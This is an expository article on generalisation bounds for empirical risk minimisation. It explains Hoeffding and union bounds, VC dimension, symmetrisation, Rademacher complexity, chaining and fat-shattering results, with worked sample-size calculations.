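# Generalisation bounds for empirical risk minimisation as a function of training-set size

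## Training loss, true risk and the difference between them

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a predictor from a fixed set of candidates, called the class, by measuring each candidate's average error on a sample of past examples and keeping the one with the lowest average. Least-squares and logistic regression work this way, and so, at least as an idealisation, does the training of a neural network. The theory behind ERM began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s together with the support vector machine, a classification algorithm (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). The error on the sample is known, but the aim is a low error on unseen examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the difference between these two errors. Most such bounds shrink as the sample grows, at a speed that depends on the class, the loss and the source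 of the data.

### Loss, risk and a class of three classifiers

An example is an input together with its label: the text of an email, say, and the word "spam" or "not spam". A predictor f maps inputs to labels. A loss function puts a number on each prediction, and in classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true risk L(f) is the expected loss of f on a fresh example. Under the 0–1 loss it is simply the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution that produces the examples. What one can compute is the empirical risk, or training loss, on a sample of n examples:

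Lₙ(f) = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

ERM returns a predictor f̂ with the smallest training loss Lₙ in the class. The smallest true risk in the class is L*, and g is a predictor that attains it.

In a toy problem adapted from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "plus" from 0.5 upwards and "minus" below. The class contains three classifiers, which switch from minus to plus at 0.4, 0.55 and 0.8. Each is wrong only between its switch point and 0.5, so its true risk is the length of that interval. Suppose ten draws give 0.07, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.77.

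| Switch point | Training loss | True risk | True risk minus training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

ERM picks the classifier that switches at 0.4, because no sample point happened to fall between 0.4 and 0.5. The best classifier in the class is the one at 0.55. Three numbers describe what has gone on:

- The **generalisation gap** is the true risk of the chosen predictor minus its training loss, here 0.10.
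- The **excess risk** is the true risk of the chosen predictor minus L*, here 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.
- The **uniform deviation** is the largest absolute difference between training loss and true risk anywhere in the class, here 0.20. It comes from the classifier at 0.8, which ERM was never going to pick.

The generalisation gap measures how closely the training loss matches the chosen predictor's true risk, while the excess risk measures how much worse that predictor is than the best in the class. A classifier that answers "plus" to everything has a true risk of 0.5 in this problem and, on a large sample, a training loss near 0.5, so its gap is tiny even though it is useless. Terminology varies in the literature. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, call a learning rule consistent when its excess risk vanishes and say that it generalises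 when its gap vanishes, but they note that other authors use "consistent" to mean both at once. Excess risk also goes by "regret" and "estimation error", and some authors measure it against the best of all predictors instead of the best in the class.

### Independent draws from one distribution

Almost everything that follows assumes that the n examples are drawn independently from a single distribution and that the fresh example comes from the same distribution. The theory makes no other assumption about the distribution, so labels can be noisy, as when a person sorting emails puts some in the wrong folder, and the input need not determine the label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any guess at that height is wrong at least 40% of the time.

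Independence is a strong requirement. It is reasonable for handwritten digits collected from many writers, but it fails in drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists hand-pick which compounds to label, and the labelled compounds do not represent the rest. Overlapping windows cut from one time series are not independent either, and if the distribution drifts between training and use, the training sample no longer represents new examples. Researchers have extended the theory to some of these cases, but the standard bounds do not cover them.

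### One predictor, fixed in advance

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and somebody has settled on f before looking at the sample. Then Lₙ(f) is an average of n independent numbers, each with mean L(f), and the law of large numbers carries it to L(f) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, adds a speed:

P( |Lₙ(f) − L(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side of this bound equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for n gives a sample size of n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is ln 40 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 samples are enough to put the measured error within 0.05 of the true error with 95% confidence.

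The formula depends on neither the predictor nor the data distribution. A single threshold and a network with billions of parameters need the same 738 examples, provided the predictor was chosen independently of those examples. Because it is so general, the formula requires more examples than the normal approximation that pollsters use, which needs about 385 in the worst case, when the true error is one half, and fewer when the true error is small.

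### What choosing does to the training loss

ERM violates the proviso because it chooses a predictor after seeing the data. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in the lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*, calls the fixed-predictor case "verification" as opposed to learning, and illustrates the difference with coins. A fair coin comes up heads ten times in ten tosses about 0.1% of the time. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one shows ten heads is more than 60%, so that result would not suggest the coin is special.

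The same thing happens with the 738 samples if ERM chooses among 1,000 classifiers that each label every input by tossing a fair coin, so that all of them have a true risk of exactly 0.5. For any one classifier, the probability that its training loss is more than 0.05 below its true risk is roughly 0.4%. The probability that this happens for at least one of the thousand is about 97%, and the lowest training loss among them will typically be near 0.44. ERM picks the classifier with that lowest loss. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each classifier separately. Only a small set of possible training sets gives any one classifier such a low loss, but that set differs from one classifier to the next, and together these sets cover nearly all possible training sets. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, van der Laan (2026) describes two sources of randomness, the sample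 over which one averages and the function one averages, which is random because it depends on that sample.

On average, the training loss of the ERM predictor f̂ is no higher than its true risk. Because f̂ minimises training loss, Lₙ(f̂) ≤ Lₙ(g) on every sample. The predictor g does not depend on the sample, so its expected training loss is L*. The expected training loss of f̂ is therefore at most L*, while its true risk is at least L*. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, call the minimum training loss a biased estimate in this sense.

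More data corrects the bias for the thousand coin-tossers, though it takes more than 738 examples. For some other classes, no amount of data helps. If the class in the toy problem contains every function from inputs to labels, one of the minimisers, in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's construction, stores the label of each training point and predicts "plus" everywhere else. Its training loss is 0. A new input almost surely differs from all the stored ones, so the classifier predicts "plus", which is right above 0.5 and wrong below. Its true risk is therefore 1/2, however large the training set.

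The coin-tossers and the memorising classifier also differ in excess risk. All the coin-tossers have the same true risk, so ERM's choice among them has an excess risk of zero, even though its training loss is misleading. The memorising classifier has a gap of 1/2 and, because its class includes the correct rule, an excess risk of 1/2 as well.

### Why the uniform deviation controls both

One way out is to ask for more than Hoeffding's inequality gives: that training loss and true risk be close for every predictor in the class at once, on the same sample. Then it does not matter which one ERM selects. Let Δ stand for the uniform deviation. The generalisation gap is at most Δ by definition. For the excess risk, add and subtract the two training losses:

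L(f̂) − L* = [L(f̂) − Lₙ(f̂)] + [Lₙ(f̂) − Lₙ(g)] + [Lₙ(g) − L(g)]

≤ [L(f̂) − Lₙ(f̂)] + [Lₙ(g) − L(g)], because f̂ minimises Lₙ

≤ 2Δ, because each remaining bracket is at most Δ.

So the excess risk of ERM is at most twice the uniform deviation. In the toy problem, the excess risk is 0.05 and the bound is 0.40, so the bound holds but is not very informative.

The proof uses only Lₙ(f̂) ≤ Lₙ(g). As Nagler (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, it therefore also covers a training procedure that stops short of the exact minimum, as long as it does no worse on the sample than g does. The bracket Lₙ(g) − L(g) concerns one fixed predictor, so its average is zero. Averaged over samples, the excess risk of ERM is therefore never larger than its generalisation gap. The last step, which replaces the deviations of f̂ and g with the worst deviation in the class, loosens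 the bound most. If f̂ and g make nearly the same mistakes, their deviations nearly cancel, and this step ignores the cancellation. Sharper bounds for the minimiser itself exploit it.

A small excess risk does not, conversely, imply a small uniform deviation. In the standard example, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, one adds to any class a predictor whose loss is lower than every other predictor's on every possible example. ERM always picks this predictor, so the excess risk is zero, while the uniform deviation over the rest of the class can be arbitrarily bad. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, use a similar construction to get a class of infinite complexity that ERM learns trivially. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state, as a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, that uniform convergence (the uniform deviation tending to zero) is necessary and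 sufficient for ERM to succeed, but they omit that Vapnik had to strengthen the definition of success to rule out dominating predictors of this kind.

Those examples depend on a general loss. With the 0–1 loss, no predictor can dominate a very rich class, because on any sample some other member will match it. For yes/no classification, the converse does hold in the sense that if ERM succeeds at a common rate for every distribution, the class must have uniform convergence. Both properties are equivalent to a finite VC dimension, where the VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*).

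The equivalence need not hold for a single distribution. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, every correct label is "minus", and the class consists of all classifiers that answer "plus" on some finite set of points and "minus" elsewhere. Every member has zero true risk, so ERM always has zero excess risk. Yet for any sample, some member answers "plus" on exactly the n sampled points and has a training loss of 1, so the uniform deviation is 1 at every sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) rely on this distinction in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, where they argue that uniform convergence can be necessary across all distributions without explaining why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

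### Confidence, and how many samples a rate implies

Generalisation bounds nearly always hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where the probability is over the draw of the training sample. If many laboratories each drew their own 738 examples and measured the same fixed predictor, at most about one in twenty would get an average loss that differed from the true risk by 0.05 or more. A single laboratory cannot tell whether its sample is one of the bad ones, and the inequality at that δ does not limit how misleading a bad sample may be. The guarantee also does not cover a second predictor measured on the same data, which adds its own failure probability of up to about 5%, or samples that violate the independence assumption.

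A bound of this form gives an explicit function ε(n, δ) that is valid at every n. It is stronger than the asymptotic statement that the excess risk is "of order 1/√n in probability". As van der Laan points out, the asymptotic statement does not specify the constant, lets it depend badly on δ, and may not hold until n passes some unspecified size.

The sample complexity is the number of samples that guarantees accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives the rate ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), and solving for n gives the sample complexity n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), which is 738 when ε and δ are both 0.05. The required sample size is more sensitive to ε than to δ. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises it from 738 to 1,521, while cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it to 18,445, because a rate of 1/√n, known as the slow rate, makes the sample size proportional to 1/ε². Under a fast rate,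 of order 1/n, the sample size is proportional to 1/ε, so the same improvement in accuracy takes five times the data instead of twenty-five.

Constants also matter when solving a bound for the sample size. If the uniform deviation shrinks like 1/√n, the factor of two in "twice the uniform deviation" means that the argument requires four times as many samples to guarantee an excess risk of ε as to guarantee a uniform deviation of ε. If a theorem doesn't specify its constant, we can't calculate a sufficient sample size from it. For linear regression with p possible inputs of which only s matter, van der Laan quotes an excess risk of order σ² s ln(p/δ) / n, where σ² is the noise level. The sample size therefore need grow only in proportion to s and to the logarithm of p, but we can't tell from this rate whether 500 examples are enough.

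## Upper bounds that hold for a whole class at once

Bounds for a whole class work by limiting how many samples can give a misleading error estimate for at least one of its predictors. In the example of the thousand coin-tossers, nearly all samples did.

### Finite classes

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events overlap. This is the union bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives each of M predictors a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nε²) of having a training loss that is wrong by ε or more, so

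P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²),

where Δ is again the uniform deviation. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

Solving for n instead gives a sample complexity of ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²). For a million candidates, with ε and δ both 0.05, this is ln(40,000,000) / 0.005 ≈ 3,500.9, so 3,501 samples are enough, compared with 738 for a single fixed predictor. The sample complexity depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a class a thousand times larger needs about 1,382 more samples.

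This formula gives a requirement of 2,120 examples for the thousand coin-tossers, while a normal approximation puts the true requirement at about 1,640. Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The union bound adds almost no slack here, because the coin-tossers err independently and two of them rarely have misleading error rates on the same sample. It is much looser when the predictors resemble one another, because it counts a million nearly identical classifiers as a million separate ones.

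Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, notes that finite classes mostly arise in practice when someone trains M models and chooses among them on a separate validation set. The bound then applies to the validation set, and 3,501 validation examples suffice for a million models. In principle the bound also covers any model stored on a computer. A model with p parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a class of at most 2^(32p) members, so the bound requires roughly 4,436 samples per parameter at the same ε and δ.

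The members of the class need not share the failure probability equally. Seldin treats δ as a budget. Before seeing the data, one assigns each predictor f a weight π(f), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows f to fail with probability π(f)δ. The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ, and so, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

L(f) ≤ Lₙ(f) + √( ln(1/(π(f)δ)) / (2n) ).

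The union bound with unequal weights works even for an infinite class, provided its members can be listed one by one. Seldin applies it to binary decision trees, of which there are 2^(2^k) at depth k, and gives deeper trees smaller weights. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.075 to the training error for a tree of depth 3 and 0.31 for a tree of depth 8. The guarantee fails if the weights are chosen after looking at the data.

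### Infinite classes and the number of labellings

Suppose the classifiers of the toy problem may switch from minus to plus at any point between 0 and 1. The class is now uncountable, so neither version of the union bound applies. But these classifiers produce only n + 1 different labellings of n sample points, because all classifiers that switch between the same two neighbouring sample points label the sample the same way.

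The growth function G(n) is the largest number of ways a class can label n points, over all placements of the points. For thresholds it is n + 1. Lines through the origin of the plane can label two points in all four ways, but three points in at most six of the eight. The VC dimension d is the largest n for which G(n) = 2ⁿ, so it is 1 for thresholds and 2 for lines through the origin. For linear classifiers in p dimensions whose boundaries need not pass through the origin, it is p + 1.

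Sauer's lemma, which Sauer, Shelah, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis found independently, limits the growth function beyond that point:

G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i points out of n. The proof sets one point aside and looks at the labellings of the other n − 1. Some extend to the last point in one way only and others in both ways, so the total number of labellings is the number of patterns on n − 1 points plus the number of patterns that extend both ways. The patterns on n − 1 points still shatter at most d points, meaning that they label at most d points in every possible way. The patterns that extend both ways shatter at most d − 1, because adding the last point to any set they shatter gives a larger shattered set. If B(n,d) is the largest possible count, then B(n,d) ≤ B(n−1,d) + B(n−1,d−1), and by induction this recursion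 gives the sum of binomial coefficients.

The growth function therefore either equals 2ⁿ for every n or eventually grows no faster than a polynomial. A class with d = 10 can label 1,000 points in at most about 2 × 10²⁴ ways, out of about 10³⁰¹ possible labellings.

### The ghost sample

G(n) cannot simply replace M in the union bound. Two thresholds that label the sample identically have the same training loss but different true risks, because the true risk depends on inputs outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed the true risk from the problem by imagining a second sample. In Seldin's version, the argument runs as follows:

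1. Imagine n further examples, the ghost sample, and let L′ₙ(f) be the average loss on them. Suppose that some f has a true risk at least ε above its training loss. The ghost sample is independent of the choice of f, so by Hoeffding's inequality L′ₙ(f) is at least L(f) − ε/2 with probability one half or more. In that case L′ₙ(f) exceeds Lₙ(f) by at least ε/2. The probability that some f has L(f) − Lₙ(f) ≥ ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some f has L′ₙ(f) − Lₙ(f) ≥ ε/2.
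2. Drawing 2n examples and splitting them at random into two halves gives the same distribution as drawing the two samples one after the other. Once the 2n examples are fixed, the class produces at most G(2n) different sequences of losses on them.
3. For one such sequence, a difference of ε/2 between the halves means that each half lies ε/4 away from the average of all 2n losses. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement, and it limits the probability of such a split to exp(−nε²/8).
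4. The union bound over the G(2n) sequences gives

P( some f has L(f) − Lₙ(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

Step 1 is called symmetrisation because it makes the two samples interchangeable. It uses Hoeffding's inequality in a form that fails for very small samples, but for those the final bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially. If G is a polynomial, the exponential factor shrinks faster than G grows, so the probability tends to zero. If G(2n) is 2²ⁿ, the right-hand side grows with n and the bound is useless.

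Inserting Sauer's lemma and solving for n gives the condition

n ≥ (8/ε²) · ( d ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ) ).

The sample size n appears on both sides of the inequality. Apart from logarithms, n/d is of order 1/ε², so ln(2en/d) is of order log(1/ε), and the classical sample complexity is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The constants are large. With ε = δ = 0.05, the inequality requires about 48,600 samples for thresholds, using their exact growth function, and about 405,500 for a class with d = 10. The figure for thresholds can be compared with the best possible answer. For the events "the input is at most t", which have the same growth function n + 1, Massart proved in 1990 that Hoeffding's formula holds unchanged for all t at once, so 738 samples are enough. The ghost-sample argument is loose by a factor of more than 60 here, partly because the only property of thresholds it uses is the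 number of labellings.

### Fitting random labels

Swapping the i-th real example with the i-th ghost example changes the sign of their difference and leaves its distribution unchanged. One can therefore put an independent random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, in front of each difference, and this leads to a measure of complexity finer than a count. The Rademacher complexity of a class is the expected value, over the signs and the sample, of

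the largest value over f of (1/n) · (σ₁ ℓ₁(f) + … + σₙ ℓₙ(f)),

where ℓᵢ(f) is the loss of f on example i. Call it Rad. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

L(f) ≤ Lₙ(f) + 2 Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof first bounds the largest value of L(f) − Lₙ(f) relative to its mean, then bounds the mean. Replacing one example changes this largest value by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of independent variables, it exceeds its mean by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Symmetrisation introduces a second, independent sample and bounds the mean by 2 Rad, one Rad for each sample.

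For binary classifiers and the 0–1 loss, 2 Rad is the average of 1 − 2e over many runs of ERM on coin-toss labels, where e is the training error of each run. It is 0 for a class with a single classifier, which gets half the random labels wrong on average, and 1 for a class that can fit any labelling, which makes the bound vacuous. With 738 samples, the best of the thousand coin-tossing classifiers has an error near 0.44, so 2 Rad is about 0.12. The actual gap is about half that, 0.06, because symmetrisation also counts the fluctuation of the ghost sample.

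Unlike the VC dimension, Rad depends on the distribution of the inputs, so it can be small for a rich class on benign data. Its empirical version keeps the sample fixed and averages only over the signs. One can compute this version from the data, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that using it makes the bound only slightly looser. According to *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022), a reverse argument, desymmetrisation, bounds the uniform deviation from below in terms of Rad. A class that fits random labels well therefore has a large uniform deviation on that distribution, so no valid bound on that deviation can be small.

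### Removing the logarithm

For a finite set of N vectors in n dimensions, Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity by r √(2 ln N / n), where r is the largest root-mean-square size of a vector. The outputs of the thousand coin-tossers are vectors of +1s and −1s, so r = 1 and the lemma gives 0.137, close to the 0.12 above. Applied to all labellings of a class with VC dimension d, it gives √(2d ln(en/d)/n), which again contains a logarithmic factor. Like the union bound, Massart's lemma counts every labelling in full, even one that differs from another at a single point.

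One can instead approximate the class by a smaller set of representatives, called a cover. Zhang's lecture slides *Uniform Convergence* apply this to thresholds with uniform inputs and noisy labels. Every threshold lies within r of some member of a grid of about 1/r thresholds, and a union bound over the grid with r = 2/n limits the excess risk of ERM to 2/n + √(2 ln((n+2)/δ)/n). A bound from a single cover still contains a logarithm of n, because making the grid finer improves the approximation but adds members to the union bound.

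Haussler's 1995 covering bound applies to any class of VC dimension d. To approximate every classifier up to disagreement on a fraction r of the points, (C/r)^d representatives are enough, where C is a universal constant. This bound does not depend on the number of points n. A cover within root-mean-square distance 2⁻ⁱ must keep the fraction of disagreements to order 4⁻ⁱ, so the logarithm of its size can be kept to order d·i.

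Dudley's chaining method uses covers at all these distances together. Let fᵢ be the representative of f at distance 2⁻ⁱ. Then f is the sum of the corrections f₁ − f₀, f₂ − f₁ and so on, plus a negligible remainder. The i-th correction has size of order 2⁻ⁱ, and the number of possible corrections is at most the number of pairs of representatives, so Massart's lemma bounds its contribution by a constant times 2⁻ⁱ √(d·i/n). Finer covers have many more members, but their corrections are small enough that this bound still shrinks as i grows. The sum of √i / 2ⁱ over all i is about 1.35, whatever n is, so the total bound is a constant times √(d/n), the form in which *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) quotes the result.

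The sample complexity for uniform deviation falls accordingly from (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² to order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

*Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to the combination of Dudley's method, Haussler's bound and Talagrand's work on empirical processes. The theorem gives the order of growth but not the constant, so for a small class and a moderate ε, the classical inequality, with its explicit constant 8, may still be the only one that gives a numerical bound.

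### Why the order cannot improve

If the class can label some d points in every possible way, inputs are drawn uniformly from those points, and each sample's label is an independent fair coin toss, then every classifier has a true risk of exactly 1/2. In a sample of size n, each point appears about n/d times, and the class contains a classifier that gives each point its more frequent label. The majority share among m coin tosses exceeds one half by about 0.4/√m on average, so this classifier has a training loss of about 1/2 − 0.4√(d/n). The uniform deviation is therefore at least of order √(d/n). For d = 10, the average gap between this classifier's true risk and training loss falls below 0.05 only after roughly 640 samples.

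The other term in the sample complexity is unavoidable even for a single predictor. If its true risk is 1/2, its training loss behaves like the share of heads in n fair coin tosses, and keeping that share within ε of 1/2 with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² tosses when δ is small. The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on d, ε and δ in the same way, and any improvement must use more than the VC dimension. Massart's result for thresholds, for example, improves the constant but not the order.

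As with the thousand coin-tossers, the excess risk here is zero, so the example limits guarantees about the deviation alone.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no rate holds for all distributions. Seldin proves this by picking 2n points that the class can label in every way, drawing n examples uniformly from them and choosing the correct labelling at random. Some classifier in the class has zero training loss but does no better than guessing on the points outside the sample. These make up at least half of the 2n points, so its expected true risk is at least 1/4. A larger n does not help, because the distribution can change with n.

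### Linear predictors of bounded norm

Linear classifiers in p dimensions have VC dimension p + 1, which suggests that n must exceed p by a wide margin. Limiting the size of the weights changes this. Suppose the predictor is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, the weight vector w has length at most B, and every input has length at most R. For fixed inputs and signs, the largest correlation has a closed form:

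largest value over w of (1/n) ⟨w, σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ⟩ = (B/n) ‖σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ‖,

because the best w points in the direction of the signed sum. The expected squared length of that sum is ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖², since the cross terms carry independent signs and average to zero. This is at most nR², and an average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length. Hence

Rad ≤ (B/n) · √(nR²) = BR/√n.

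This calculation does not depend on the dimension, so it holds even in the infinite-dimensional spaces into which the kernels of support vector machines map data. A loss that changes by at most ρ when the prediction changes by 1 multiplies Rad by at most ρ. With ρ = 1 and BR = 10, the term 2 Rad falls to 0.05 at 160,000 samples.

The bound can still depend on the dimension p through R. If each coordinate of x has a typical size of 1, the length of x is about √p, and the bound becomes B√(p/n). The required sample size depends on the length of the vectors rather than on the number of parameters.

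The confidence term √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) requires a bounded loss, which excludes the logistic and hinge losses. Practitioners use these losses because they make ERM a convex problem that a computer can solve. Nakakita (2025), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Binary Linear Classification via Isoperimetry*, replaces boundedness with conditions on the distribution. In the simplest case, the inputs are Gaussian with a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the labels are independent coin tosses, and the classifier has no intercept. The confidence term is then ρB√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which again does not depend on the dimension. Here the uniform deviation vanishes when n is large compared with the effective rank, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by their largest variance in any one direction.

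### Real-valued predictors

Counting labellings does not work for predictors that output real numbers, such as prices or probabilities, because an infinite class can produce infinitely many different outputs on a single point. The fat-shattering dimension considers only differences of at least a chosen size. At scale γ, it is the largest number d of points x₁, …, x_d for which we can fix thresholds r₁, …, r_d such that, for every way of marking the points "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least rᵢ + γ/2 at each point marked high and at most rᵢ − γ/2 at each point marked low. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, the dimension at scale 1 is the VC dimension.

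For linear predictors with the limits B and R, the dimension at scale γ is at most 4B²R²/γ², by a calculation much like the one above. The dimension grows as γ shrinks. Results from the 1990s showed that a bounded class has uniform convergence exactly when this dimension is finite at every positive scale.

If the fat-shattering dimension is known only at scale γ, an error of about γ is unavoidable. The class of all functions with values strictly inside an interval of length γ has dimension 0 at that scale, because no two values differ by as much as γ. But for any sample, some function in the class is near the bottom of the interval on the sampled points and near the top everywhere else. If no single input has positive probability, that function's sample average is below its expected value by almost γ, whatever the sample size n. The natural target is therefore an error of γ + ε, where more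 data can shrink only ε.

No proof before 2026 reached this target. The bounds of the 1990s guaranteed an error of Cγ + ε for some constant C greater than 1, and their sample sizes included extra logarithmic factors. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice, 2023) removed a squared logarithmic factor and reached the same order as for binary classifiers, but kept the constant in front of γ. Aiyer and colleagues reached γ + ε in 2026, but their sample size still includes logarithmic factors.

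In October 2026, Alon and colleagues proved both at once. If functions with values between −1 and 1 have fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ, then order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples keep every sample average within γ + ε of its expectation, with probability at least 1 − δ. They also constructed, for every γ and d, a class that needs this many samples when ε and δ are small. The construction adds a small function of the kind just described, free to vary by almost γ, to a hard class of yes/no classifiers, so that the two errors add up.

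More data cannot reduce the γ term in the error, so its constant matters. Standard chaining multiplies γ by four, which at γ = 0.1 gives an error of 0.4 + ε instead of 0.1 + ε. This happens because the radii of the covers now shrink only to γ/2 rather than to zero. If a function lies within distance a of one representative and within a smaller distance b of the next, the two representatives may be as far apart as a + b. At radii of 0.051 and 0.050, the step between them can be 0.101, although the approximation has hardly improved. Alon and colleagues shorten the step by moving the second representative towards the first. The functions close to both fit inside a ball of radius b whose centre is at most √(a² − b²) from the first representative, which is 0.010 in this example. The steps now shrink to zero, which leaves an error of γ + ε, where γ is unavoidable.

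The theorem uses the dimension at only one scale, so it does not always give the best bound for a particular class. For linear predictors, the bound is γ plus a constant times BR/(γ√n), which is of order n^(−1/4) at the best choice of γ. Calculating Rad directly gave n^(−1/2) for the same class.

### Four times the data

Apart from that last example and the classical bound's logarithm, every rate so far is a constant divided by √n, so halving the error takes four times the data. The table gives sufficient sample sizes at δ = 0.05. The last row uses the ghost-sample bound with Sauer's lemma and limits only how far the training loss can fall below the true loss.

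| Class | Error 0.05 | Error 0.025 | Error 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed predictor | 738 | 2,952 | 11,805 |
| A million predictors | 3,501 | 14,004 | 56,015 |
| VC dimension 10 | about 406,000 | about 1.81 million | about 8.02 million |

In the last row, each halving of the target multiplies the required sample size by about 4.4 to 4.5, because the logarithm grows as well. The class affects how many samples the first target takes but has little effect on this factor. Under a fixed √n law, 10,000 extra examples tighten the bound much less when added to a million than when added to 5,000.

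The 1/√n rate comes from averaging. The average of n independent losses has standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single loss, so the rate applies even to a single predictor when its loss is noisy. With the 0–1 loss, σ is largest at a true risk of 1/2 and small for a predictor that rarely errs, which allows faster rates for the minimiser itself. For large trained networks, the constants in these bounds are usually so large that the bounds are vacuous at any realistic n.

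## Upper bounds for the minimiser itself

The excess risk of ERM can fall faster than the 1/√n rate of the uniform deviation, because ERM only compares training losses. It returns a predictor f instead of the best predictor g only if f does at least as well as g on the same sample. If f is clearly worse than g, this can be much less likely than a large gap between f's training loss and its true risk.

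### A class with a perfect predictor

Suppose the class has M members, the loss is the 0–1 loss, and some member makes no errors (the realisable setting). ERM then returns a predictor with zero training loss. A predictor with a true risk above ε labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such predictor survives the whole sample is at most M e^(−εn). This equals δ at

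n = ln(M/δ) / ε.

For a million candidates, with ε and δ both 0.05, the bound is ln(20,000,000) / 0.05 ≈ 336.2, so 337 samples are enough, compared with 3,501 from the bound on the uniform deviation. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for a true risk of 1/2. For a predictor with a true risk of 0.05, it gives an upper bound of about 19% on the probability of a perfect score on 337 examples, while the actual probability is about 3 in 100 million.

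The assumption that the class contains a perfect predictor only guarantees that ERM reaches zero training loss. The bound on true risk holds for any member of a fixed class that makes no training errors, even if the class contains no perfect predictor.

The ghost-sample argument extends this to infinite classes. Suppose f makes no errors on the sample but has a true risk of at least ε. If εn is at least 8, f makes at least εn/2 errors on the ghost sample with probability one half or more. All of its errors among the 2n examples then lie in the second half, and a random split puts k errors there with probability at most 2^(−k). The union bound over the G(2n) possible error patterns gives

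P( some f has Lₙ(f) = 0 and L(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 G(2n) 2^(−εn/2).

With Sauer's lemma, this leads to the following sufficient sample sizes at δ = 0.05.

| Class, when ERM reaches zero training loss | Error 0.05 | Error 0.025 | Error 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million predictors | 337 | 673 | 1,345 |
| VC dimension 10 | about 4,750 | about 10,400 | about 22,600 |

When L* and the training loss are both zero, the generalisation gap, the excess risk and the true risk are equal, so a bound on one applies to all three. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, recall the classical result that for a class of VC dimension d, the true risk is at most of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. For some classes, ERM cannot avoid the ln(n/d) factor. Halving the error takes about twice the data, instead of the four times needed at the 1/√n rate.

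### When the best predictor makes few errors

Labels usually contain some noise, so L* is rarely zero, but much of the advantage remains when it is small. The number of errors a fixed predictor f makes on n examples has variance at most nL(f), so its training loss typically deviates from L(f) by about √(L(f)/n). A Chernoff bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training loss of f is at most √(2L(f) ln(1/δ)/n) below its true risk.

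For a finite class, one applies this inequality to every member and a similar one, from above, to g alone. Since Lₙ(f̂) ≤ Lₙ(g), adding the two gives

L(f̂) ≤ L* + √(2L* t/n) + t/(3n) + √(2L(f̂) t/n), where t = ln((M+1)/δ).

Solving this quadratic inequality in √L(f̂) gives an upper bound on L(f̂). For a million candidates, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the excess risk is at most 0.0044 when L* = 0, 0.016 when L* = 0.01 and 0.062 when L* = 0.25. Twice the uniform deviation gives 0.059 in all three cases, so the new bound is much tighter for small L* but slightly looser for L* = 0.25.

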